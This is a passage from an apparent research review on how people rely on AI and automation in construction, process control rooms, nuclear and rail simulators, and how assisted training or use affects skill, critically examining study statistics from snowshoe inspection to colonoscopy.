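Suppose an AI examines 100,000 scenes, and 100 of them contain a serious hazard. It flags 95 of the hazards and 2% of the safe scenes. The safe scenes produce 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 20 is real. A worker who ignores every alarm will be right about 95% of the time, but will miss all 95 hazards the AI found. For half the alarms to be real, the AI would have to flag no more than about 1 safe scene in 1,000. A firm can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more hazards.

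An accurate alarm can also be unnecessary. A device that sounds whenever a vehicle comes close will sound for an excavator that the worker is already watching. *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* (2020) describes a system that accounts for where the worker is facing. The researchers attached a cone-shaped sensor to the head of a virtual mannequin to count how many alarms were unnecessary when a system ignored the worker's field of view. The simulation could not measure how these alarms affect people, including whether workers tire of them.

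That effect is called habituation, the gradual loss of response to something that keeps happening. A researcher interviewed by Construction Dive describes construction workers becoming so used to warning signs and alarms that they stop noticing them. Because habituation takes repeated exposure, experiments that last a few minutes will tend to miss it and to overstate how effective warning systems would be after months on a site.

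### Warnings in a virtual building site

Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh (2025), in *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction*, tested a system that warns workers about approaching drones. At Purdue University, 105 students with construction backgrounds laid blocks in mixed reality, which combines real objects with a virtual scene. They used a real lifting machine and applied mortar by hand while three virtual drones flew in, one to inspect their work, one to bring design changes and one to deliver mortar. Each student worked for seven minutes with an AI assistant and seven minutes without it, in varying order. The assistant announced, by sound and on a display, which drone was coming and from where.

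Students first looked at an approaching drone after 7.3 seconds on average with the assistant and 13.3 seconds without it. They also laid 28% fewer blocks with it. The paper reports output of 16.1 and 22.2 bricks a minute, but these figures look more like totals for the whole task. Both differences were far too large to attribute to chance. The effect on output was larger, at about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the time to first look.

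The students rated the assistant as very useful and hardly distracting. Chang and colleagues think the drones themselves were the distraction, because people who knew a drone was coming then watched it. On a real site, that could be sensible if the drone was dangerous but a waste of time otherwise. Some students ignored the warnings, most often for the inspection drone, which required no action from them. This counts as underreliance only if the drone could have hurt them.

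The assistant made no mistakes in this experiment, so the experiment could not test for overreliance. The results are also based on eye movements, and the circuit-board experiment suggests that people may look at something without taking it in.

Assistance can also draw attention away from hazards that it doesn't cover. Chaudhari (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction*, had 100 workers from the construction industry fit missing pipes and conduits to a full-size panel. They followed either paper drawings or a three-dimensional model that a headset projected onto their view of the panel. Ninety seconds into the task, a researcher turned on a flashing red light that represented a gas leak, and the workers had to switch it off.

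Among the 73 workers whose times could be compared, those with headsets took significantly longer to respond to the light. Another six never noticed it. They made up 2.7% of the workers with paper drawings and about 9% of those with headsets, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion on their own. The headsets showed ordinary design models and no AI advice, but they are a likely way to deliver such advice on a building site. Chaudhari found that they also reduced rework. None of the workers had used a headset before or been trained on one, so some of the delay might disappear with practice.

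*Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* (2024) examines the degree of automation more directly. Participants used a tool that assessed whether a scaffold design was safe. The researchers divided them into four groups, one for each combination of lower or higher automation and a less or more transparent explanation of the tool's logic. They measured trust, mental workload and situation awareness with questionnaires and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp.

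The level of automation had no significant effect on any of these measures. Greater transparency was associated with significantly higher trust and better ratings of the tool, especially when the level of automation was low. The automation result is at most weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, which predicts worse performance when automation fails. This experiment instead measured people's mental states and their opinions of the tool, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Higher trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable, since an explanation that made people trust a wrong assessment of a scaffold would increase the danger.

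### What happens when the AI is wrong

In a part of the experiment with 98 workers, Chaudhari also planted an error in the building plans. One conduit was the wrong length, so two parts met the wrong metal box. Half the workers were told that AI had produced the plans, and the rest that a certified engineer had. The workers rated their trust in the plans from 1 to 7 before and after the task.

After the error, trust that the plans were free of safety hazards fell by 0.59 points among workers who thought AI had produced them, and by 0.34 points among those who thought an engineer had. Chaudhari reports that the first drop was statistically significant and the second was not (*p* = 0.103). However, the test statistic given for the second (*t* = 2.36, with 48 people) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02, so trust in the engineer's plans probably fell too. The results therefore offer little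 support for the idea that workers forgive people's errors more readily than AI's. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how fast they worked or how much they had to redo. The experiment measured trust, not whether anyone followed the faulty instruction, so it can't show how often workers over-relied on AI.

In a simulated bricklaying task described by Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh (2023), participants trusted a robot less after it made errors. Under time pressure, they tended to trust the faulty robot again, sometimes too much, and their situation awareness fell. In other sessions described in Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming*, the researchers staged a more alarming malfunction in which a virtual drone flew into the participant's body.

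Experiments outside industry show more clearly how people respond to wrong answers from AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports several experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched. In all of them, accuracy fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. Mistakes had no consequences for the participants, so they may have checked less than someone deciding whether a scaffold is safe.

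It can be even harder to notice that a good system is getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians used an AI whose reliability declined over four blocks. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians said they had noticed the decline, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. Yet their average trust had fallen a little, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have reacted to the errors without recognising a pattern. A drop in trust alone would be little help on a building site, where someone has to report a failing detector before anyone can repair it.

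Poor assistance can still be better than none. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), participants searched for a letter T among many Ls, with possible targets marked by boxes supposedly from a machine-learning system. When a T was present, the boxes substantially improved performance even if they were right only half the time. The targets were hard to find but easy to confirm, so a correct box helped a lot and participants could dismiss a wrong one. Many hazards on a building site are either easy to find or hard to confirm. A worker may see at once that a guardrail is missing, but may be unable to tell by looking whether a trench wall is about to collapse.

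### Taking more risk when protected

Workers can also respond to protection by taking more risks, which safety researchers call risk compensation. The theory is that people tolerate a certain level of risk, so if a safety measure makes a job feel safer, they become less careful until it feels as risky as before. Unlike complacency, risk compensation changes how people do the job, such as how close to a roof edge they will work.

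Mohammadhasanzadeh (2020), in *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies*, tested this with a simulated roofing job. Students fixed shingles to a real section of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, on a laboratory floor. Projected images, wind and sound made it seem that they were working on a two-storey house, according to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*. In varying order, each student worked without fall protection, with a fall-arrest system (a harness and line that stop a fall), and with both that system and a guardrail. Sensors tracked their movements.

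With more protection, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it more and spent longer at risk of falling. Measures of risk-taking rose by up to 55%. Participants also had more near misses, and their behaviour changed most with the guardrail. People with a high tolerance for risk and those who sought excitement were the most likely to respond this way.

Mohammadhasanzadeh argues that such behaviour can cancel the benefit of safety equipment. Whether it does depends on how well the equipment works. If potential falls rise by the full 55%, a guardrail that stops more than about 36% of them still reduces actual falls, because 1.55 × 0.64 is just under 1. A sound guardrail should easily exceed that, but a warning system that workers often miss or ignore might not.

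The experiment probably shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The participants knew they could not really fall, and had no experience of roofing or of seeing a colleague injured. They also tried all three levels of protection, so they could compare them, unlike a roofer who wears the same harness every day. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Applying the result to AI requires more evidence. A guardrail is still there when a roofer stops paying attention, but a hazard detector protects a worker only if it goes off and the worker responds in time. Workers who go closer to a machine because they expect a warning have no protection if the detector misses it. To test whether AI warnings lead people to go closer to hazards, researchers would have to record how close they go with the warnings on and off. In the bricklaying experiment with drones, Chang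 and colleagues measured how soon people looked up and how much they built, but not how much risk they took.

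## Simulator studies of control-room operators

Unlike a circuit board under inspection, a chemical process keeps changing while its operator decides what to do. Researchers study control-room work in simulators, where they can make a valve fail without endangering anyone.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested an AI recommender in the simulated formaldehyde plant from the first section. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with an alarm list and on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had the recommender.

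Each participant faced three faults. In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank stopped working and the flow of nitrogen into the tank fell, so the participant had to set the flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to slow the fall in pressure. The third fault, in a temperature controller, needed a repair outside the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to fix it, and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

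### How the recommender reaches its advice

The recommender uses a network of probabilities, called a dynamic influence diagram, which links the plant's readings to possible faults, the operator's options and the cost of each outcome. To find a fault, the software first calculates whether the current readings conflict with each other:

conflict = log [ P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all the readings together) ]

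The result is positive when the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose the automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time, but both happen together only 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 3.8%, which is 38 times the actual figure, so the readings conflict. The software then adds possible faults to the calculation. If assuming a failed control valve brings the result below zero, the software reports that fault.

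The software then compares the possible actions. For each one, it multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results, looking ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. A tank explosion, for example, counts as a loss of about $1 million. In the first scenario, the best action is to turn off the automatic control and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), narrows this to 5.6. The operator sees the exact figure if it lies within the range from the influence diagram, and otherwise sees the range.

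### Faster reactions but less awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to make the first correct move, such as switching a valve to manual, and to carry out the main correction, such as setting the right flow. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Scenario | First move, no AI | First move, with AI | Correction, no AI | Correction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
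| 1. Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The recommender clearly sped up the first move in the first two scenarios. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The evidence on corrections is weaker, since only the second scenario showed a significant difference. Some of the time saved probably came from earlier warning, because the recommender can predict a problem before the alarm sounds. The experiment cannot separate that benefit from that of a ready-made diagnosis.

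Results varied widely among people with the recommender. In the first scenario, the standard deviation of their first-move times was 131 seconds, larger than the average of 107 seconds. Most must have reacted quickly, while a few took several minutes.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked participants three questions during each scenario about what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to happen next. Participants with the recommender scored significantly lower overall than those without it. After each scenario, participants also rated their own awareness on ten scales, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

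The live questions are probably more reliable, because people cannot easily rate their knowledge of something they failed to notice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the recommender, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood the situation better. Working through the full procedures may have improved understanding even if nobody relied too much on the recommender. A participant who carries out a short list of correct steps has less reason to study the plant, but following the list is overreliance only if the list is wrong.

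The paper also concludes that the recommender reduced workload, but its evidence for this is weak. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, and of the six separate ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with the recommender.

No participants received deliberately wrong advice, but in the second and third scenarios the software's first advice did not solve the problem. In the second, it initially identified the control valve as the cause, then rechecked after ten seconds and identified the failed nitrogen supply. In the third, it first recommended changing a setting by hand, and when that did not work, it recommended calling the supervisor. Because the software corrected itself both times, participants did not have to overrule it, so the experiment did not measure how often they over-relied on it. Participants with the recommender knew less about the plant, but the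 experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

### Participants who set the advice aside

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe the larger project that included this experiment. The project had 92 participants in four groups. The first group used paper procedures and an unranked alarm list. The second had the same procedures but with alarms ranked by priority, the third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI recommender. The two groups in the experiment above appear to be the third and fourth.

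Many people in the fourth group ignored the AI recommender and followed the on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when they realised they had no time for a full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused when the two seemed to disagree, and gave up on the recommender. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away, and some who used the recommender skipped crucial steps.

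These are observers' notes rather than measured rates, but if many people in the AI group were not using the AI, the averages probably understate how much it speeds up those who follow it, and may also understate the loss of awareness. Since the advice was generally good, rejecting it was often underreliance, whereas Mietkiewicz and colleagues emphasise overreliance.

The project's papers also give conflicting accounts of awareness. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, which covers 47 participants with and without the recommender, reports in its abstract that awareness increased, but its introduction says that awareness may fall and that operators may rely too much on the system. The loss of awareness on live questions should therefore be tested again with experienced operators, who might read the plant's displays faster than students do.

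### The evidence for the lumberjack effect

The formaldehyde experiment compared AI assistance with none, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns different degrees of automation. Under this effect, more automation should improve routine performance and lower workload, but it should also reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 earlier studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises it, and three of that article's four authors also worked on the meta-analysis. Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, as well as either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness. The combined results supported both parts of the hypothesis.

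Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. When automation fails, professionals might cope better than students because they have years of training, or worse if years of reliable automation have led them not to expect a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, had already questioned whether the existing data could guide the design of complex workplaces.

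### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the hypothesis on licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They used data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden research project in Norway, which was run in a full-scope simulator that reproduces the workings of a whole plant. The crews carried out procedures at four degrees of automation, from doing everything by hand to having a computer system do much of the work.

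Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the leak. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

Crews' situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, while their workload and performance on the fault did not change significantly. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and handled the fault worse. The evidence for the rise in awareness is not very strong, with *p* = 0.05 for the overall comparison in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

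The presentation also covers three other nuclear simulator studies. In one, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Judging by its statistics, the study had only six participants, so it could easily have missed an effect. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

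In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while crews supervised and dealt with failures. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 likely cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study did not vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

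In the remaining study, from 1998, experts classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce these classifications from records of what the automatic systems did, different reasonable calculations gave different answers, and the two could justify almost any classification. If nobody can say which of two real situations is more automated, a designer can make little use of a rule about the degree of automation, even if it is true. The procedure experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the degree of automation themselves.

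### Whether the assistance failed

Wickens and colleagues have several objections to the nuclear test, and the most important is that the assistance never failed. The fault was a stuck valve in the plant's pressure relief system. The procedure software did not disappear, recommend a wrong step or hide a critical problem, which are the failures the lumberjack effect is about. Wickens and colleagues find it plausible that more help with managing a fault would do no harm, or would even improve performance, as long as the help keeps working.

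The formaldehyde experiment fits this view, because there too the plant failed while the assistance worked, and people with more assistance reacted faster. Neither experiment shows what operators do when a recommender suggests the wrong valve.

Wickens and colleagues also dispute the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' answers. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant more than knowledge of its changing state.

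This could explain why awareness rose in the nuclear experiment but fell in the formaldehyde one. Software that leads operators through a procedure may help them learn which readings matter while giving them less reason to follow those readings. The live questions in the formaldehyde experiment came closer to testing whether people were following events. Both kinds of knowledge are useful to an operator who has to catch wrong advice, but knowing which readings matter only helps if the operator checks them.

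Another objection is that the nuclear experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews did better in normal conditions to offset the loss the hypothesis predicts in a failure. The sample of eight crews per condition may also have been too small. If eight crews each work under two conditions, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an average difference between the conditions only if it is larger than about one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, and a smaller loss could still matter in a nuclear plant.

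Finally, operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved in the task. Wickens and colleagues argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address the sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), and calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They have since argued that the operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation.

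The extra data weaken the objection about sample size, but they still come from crews dealing with a stuck valve, so they cannot show how crews would deal with wrong instructions. The ratings deserve some weight as a warning from experienced people, although people can feel out of touch with a process and still control it.

### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and that either makes it harder for models of human performance to explain what happens. In their experiment, the stuck valve left the plant unready for the next step of the procedure, so the software could not continue. The software had no internal fault, but from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped.

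*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of automation failure. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure arises from how the automation fits into the plant. For example, a faulty sensor may make sound software behave erratically, or an automatic controller may compensate for a leak and so hide it. The third kind is poor design of the work between people and machines, including hidden modes and misleading advice.

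Skraaning's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A definition limited to broken software would exclude the 737 MAX accidents.

The same thing could happen with the formaldehyde recommender. If a nitrogen flow meter read low while the true flow was normal, the reading would still conflict with the automatic control being on. Unless the software included a faulty meter among the possible causes, it could attribute the low reading to the control valve and recommend increasing a flow that was already sufficient. Its calculations would all be correct, but following the recommendation would raise the tank's pressure. An operator could catch the error by noticing that the pressure had never fallen, which takes the kind of awareness that the live questions tested.

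In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposes broadening the idea further to treat failures as events in a whole system of people and machines. This may help in investigating accidents, but it makes the lumberjack effect harder to test, because almost anything that goes wrong in an automated plant could then count as an automation failure.

Skraaning and Jamieson are right that an operator needs to cope with all these failures, whichever component caused them. But the broader definition is only a partial defense of their earlier experiment. When a procedure stops, the crew has a reason to look for a problem, whereas wrong advice may give them a reason to stop looking. A crew that copes well with stopped procedures could therefore still cope badly with wrong advice.

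### Expert rail signallers

Rail signallers decide which trains may go where and in what order, and they reorganise traffic when something goes wrong. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The simulator reproduced the area they controlled every day and used real automation that they already knew.

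Each signaller worked for half an hour at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every route by hand. At the middle level, they could set up fixed paths that trains would follow automatically. At the highest, a system called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a station platform had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

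| | By hand | Fixed paths | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of automation improved performance over working by hand, and the small difference between them was not significant. Workload was lowest with Automatic Route Setting, but it rose most sharply under that system when the platform closed. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers who had been less involved suddenly had to take in more information.

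Signallers also spent more time sitting back and watching when they had more automation. On average, they did this for about six minutes of each 15-minute period with Automatic Route Setting, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked by hand. Individuals differed a great deal. Sitting back was not necessarily complacency, since the system handled ordinary traffic well and left signallers with less to do.

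The signallers' response to the platform closure suggests that they understood the limits of Automatic Route Setting. The system cannot always make correct decisions during disruption, so they placed electronic blocks, called reminders, to keep it from sending trains to the closed platform. They spent much more time placing reminders with Automatic Route Setting than with the simpler arrangements. This is appropriate reliance, since they let the system do what it does well and restricted it where they expected it to fail.

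The study confirms that automation can help experts in routine work, but it tests the other part of the lumberjack effect only weakly. The simulator gave one performance score for the whole half hour, so a large gain before the closure could hide a loss after it. The researcher also told signallers about the closure, so they did not have to discover the problem themselves. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated measure for rail signalling.

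### What the dispute leaves standing

Fairly good evidence, including from studies of experts, supports the claim that more automation improves routine performance, though not every study of professionals finds this. The evidence that it makes people worse at handling failures still comes mainly from laboratory studies. The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that this effect has the same size, or even the same direction, in every control room. They do not show that experienced operators are safe from it, because the assistance never gave them wrong advice.

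An air-traffic study that Balfe and colleagues cite comes closer to the missing test. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers software that detected potential conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance only when it detected every conflict. This result suggests that experience does not fully protect people when assistance misses something, but it does not show that the loss grows with the degree of automation.

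A direct test would have to compare operators who had worked for some time with different degrees of assistance, then give each of them wrong advice without warning. Only the response to the first error would be a fair test, because an operator who has just noticed the software make a mistake will probably watch it more closely. The experiment would therefore need many operators. If 80% of operators would catch the first error with little assistance and 60% would catch it with a lot, researchers would need about 80 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 80 crews if each crew decides together. Balfe and colleagues could recruit only six signallers because the signal box was short of staff.

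The Halden researchers have begun to study automation failures more directly. Skraaning describes a series of experiments, planned to run to 2026, in which operators work individually in a simulator of a small modular reactor. In some scenarios, the automation hides a plant fault or keeps working toward its usual goal without detecting that the plant has changed. In others, two automatic systems work against each other. The experiments use the simulator's built-in automation, so they may provide better evidence about hidden faults than about how operators judge an AI's written diagnosis.

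## Studies that take the assistance away and measure the skill that remains

A simulator study can show that people using an AI recommender know less about the plant on the day of the study. To find out whether months of use have also weakened an operator's skills, researchers have to switch the recommender off and test what the operator can do without it.

### What a test for skill erosion needs

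To measure skill erosion, a researcher needs at least two unaided tests, one before the assistance arrives and one after it has gone. A comparison group that never has the assistance should take both tests at the same times, because scores can also fall for other reasons, such as a harder product. The estimate is then

erosion = fall in the assisted group's unaided score − fall in the comparison group's score

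Suppose inspectors find 85% of planted defects before their factory installs a camera system, and 78% when the factory switches it off a year later. At a sister plant without cameras, the figure falls from 85% to 83%. The estimated erosion is then 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. Another test a few weeks after the switch-off would show whether the skill comes back with practice.

Failure to acquire a skill is easier to study than loss of a skill. Novices have little skill to measure at the start, so a researcher can randomly assign them to train with or without assistance and give them all a single unaided test at the end.

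Few studies of erosion come close to the full design. Skills fade over months or years, and firms seldom measure unaided skill before they install a system. Once a firm has paid for the system, it has little reason to turn it off, especially if that would put people in danger. Records of people using AI tools don't replace such studies. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the records contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

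Before-and-after tests can also mislead if participants choose how much help to take. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI available on request, then unaided again. Those who asked for AI did worse in the final phase. But they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard or disliked persisting with them, and such people might have learned less anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has the same problem. It followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked an AI-like style of practice to slower skill growth, except among users listed on elite contest rosters. Slow learners may use AI more, so the link does not show that AI slowed them down.

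### Trainee inspectors on a snowshoe line

*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct industrial experiment. At a training factory in Aix-en-Provence, 102 students who had never done the task each worked as the last of four workers on a snowshoe assembly line. For each snowshoe, they checked for earlier mistakes, recorded whether they had found one and, if not, fitted the remaining parts. The researchers modelled the task on a real factory, where workers spent about 20 seconds on each snowshoe.

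Participants trained on 30 snowshoes, six of which contained a mistake. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three kinds of training:

- **No AI:** participants found the mistakes themselves.
- **Partial automation:** the AI suggested a decision and the participant made it. The AI missed one of the six mistakes and never raised a false alarm, and participants knew that it was 83% reliable.
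- **Full automation:** the AI made the decision, always correctly, and the participant carried it out.

Participants then inspected another 30 snowshoes, with the mistakes in a different order. The researchers removed the AI for this part to simulate a failure, and measured skill by the percentage of correct decisions and the time taken.

People who had trained with full automation made significantly worse decisions than those who had trained with partial automation (*p* = 0.022). They also did worse than people who had trained without AI, though the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052). Partial automation and no AI gave almost the same results. The type of training accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores after allowing for personality (partial η² = 0.30). It had no significant effect on speed.

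The reported statistics imply that only about 33 of the 102 participants took the test without AI, or about 11 from each kind of training, because this comparison was part of a larger experiment with nine conditions after training. On that basis, the gap between full and partial automation was about 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.4 to 2.2. The direction of the gap is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. With so few people, the similar scores after partial automation and no AI are also weak evidence that partial automation does not harm trainees' skill.

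The two AI groups differed in more than who made the decision. The fully automated system was always right, while the other missed one mistake in six. Participants using the second system knew it could miss mistakes, so they had a good reason to keep searching for themselves. A factory might reproduce the result by leaving decisions to its trainees or by giving them a system that sometimes fails, but the experiment cannot show which of these matters.

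Passalacqua and colleagues suggest that motivation contributed to the better scores of people with partial automation, who felt more in control and found the training more meaningful than people with full automation. But most engagement measures did not differ between the groups, and the researchers did not test whether motivation led to the better scores. A simpler explanation is that people with full automation had no practice making decisions. The same lack of practice may have affected the robot group in the circuit-board experiment.

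### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a larger randomised trial outside industry. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

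The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3, *p* = 0.01). The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (typically three during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them alone. If this explanation is right, novices who work with good assistance get the least practice at finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill they would need most to supervise the AI.

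Results within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
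| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The programmers chose these approaches themselves, and the groups are very small. Someone who asks how the code works may be more eager to learn, with or without AI. The results in the table are a reason to run a trial that randomly assigns people to different ways of using the assistant, which could show whether those ways protect learning.

The trial lasted about an hour and paid a flat fee, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. The paper describes the result as an erosion of skills, but these programmers had never known the library, so they failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one.

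Keeping the comparison group away from AI was hard. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. A withdrawal study in a workplace where everyone carries a phone could face the same problem.

### Trainee doctors who did better after learning with AI

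The best evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides what it is. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

One study of trainees conflicts with the snowshoe experiment. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute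 longer, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, which limits what it can show about training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees that range from 14% to 36%. If training had no effect and doctors' true rates had a standard deviation of even 5 points, two groups of three would still differ by as much as the study's two groups did about one time in five. The researchers also used existing records and did not assign the training at random.

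If the benefit is real, it probably arose because the trainees still had to steer the camera and judge every box, with a supervisor present, for at least 500 examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught them to inspect more thoroughly. The fully automated snowshoe system left trainees nothing to judge. Assistance may therefore help novices learn when it shows them what to look for, but hinder learning when they no longer need to look for themselves.

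### Experienced doctors in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the software was on some days and off others.

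In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

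The study tested unaided performance before and after but had no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose by 74%. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when a rate has been unusually high.

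Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had simply become quicker.

The detection rate on examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the software arrived, though not significantly so. This is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Either the doctors had come to search so much less carefully that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would also explain part of the fall on days without AI.

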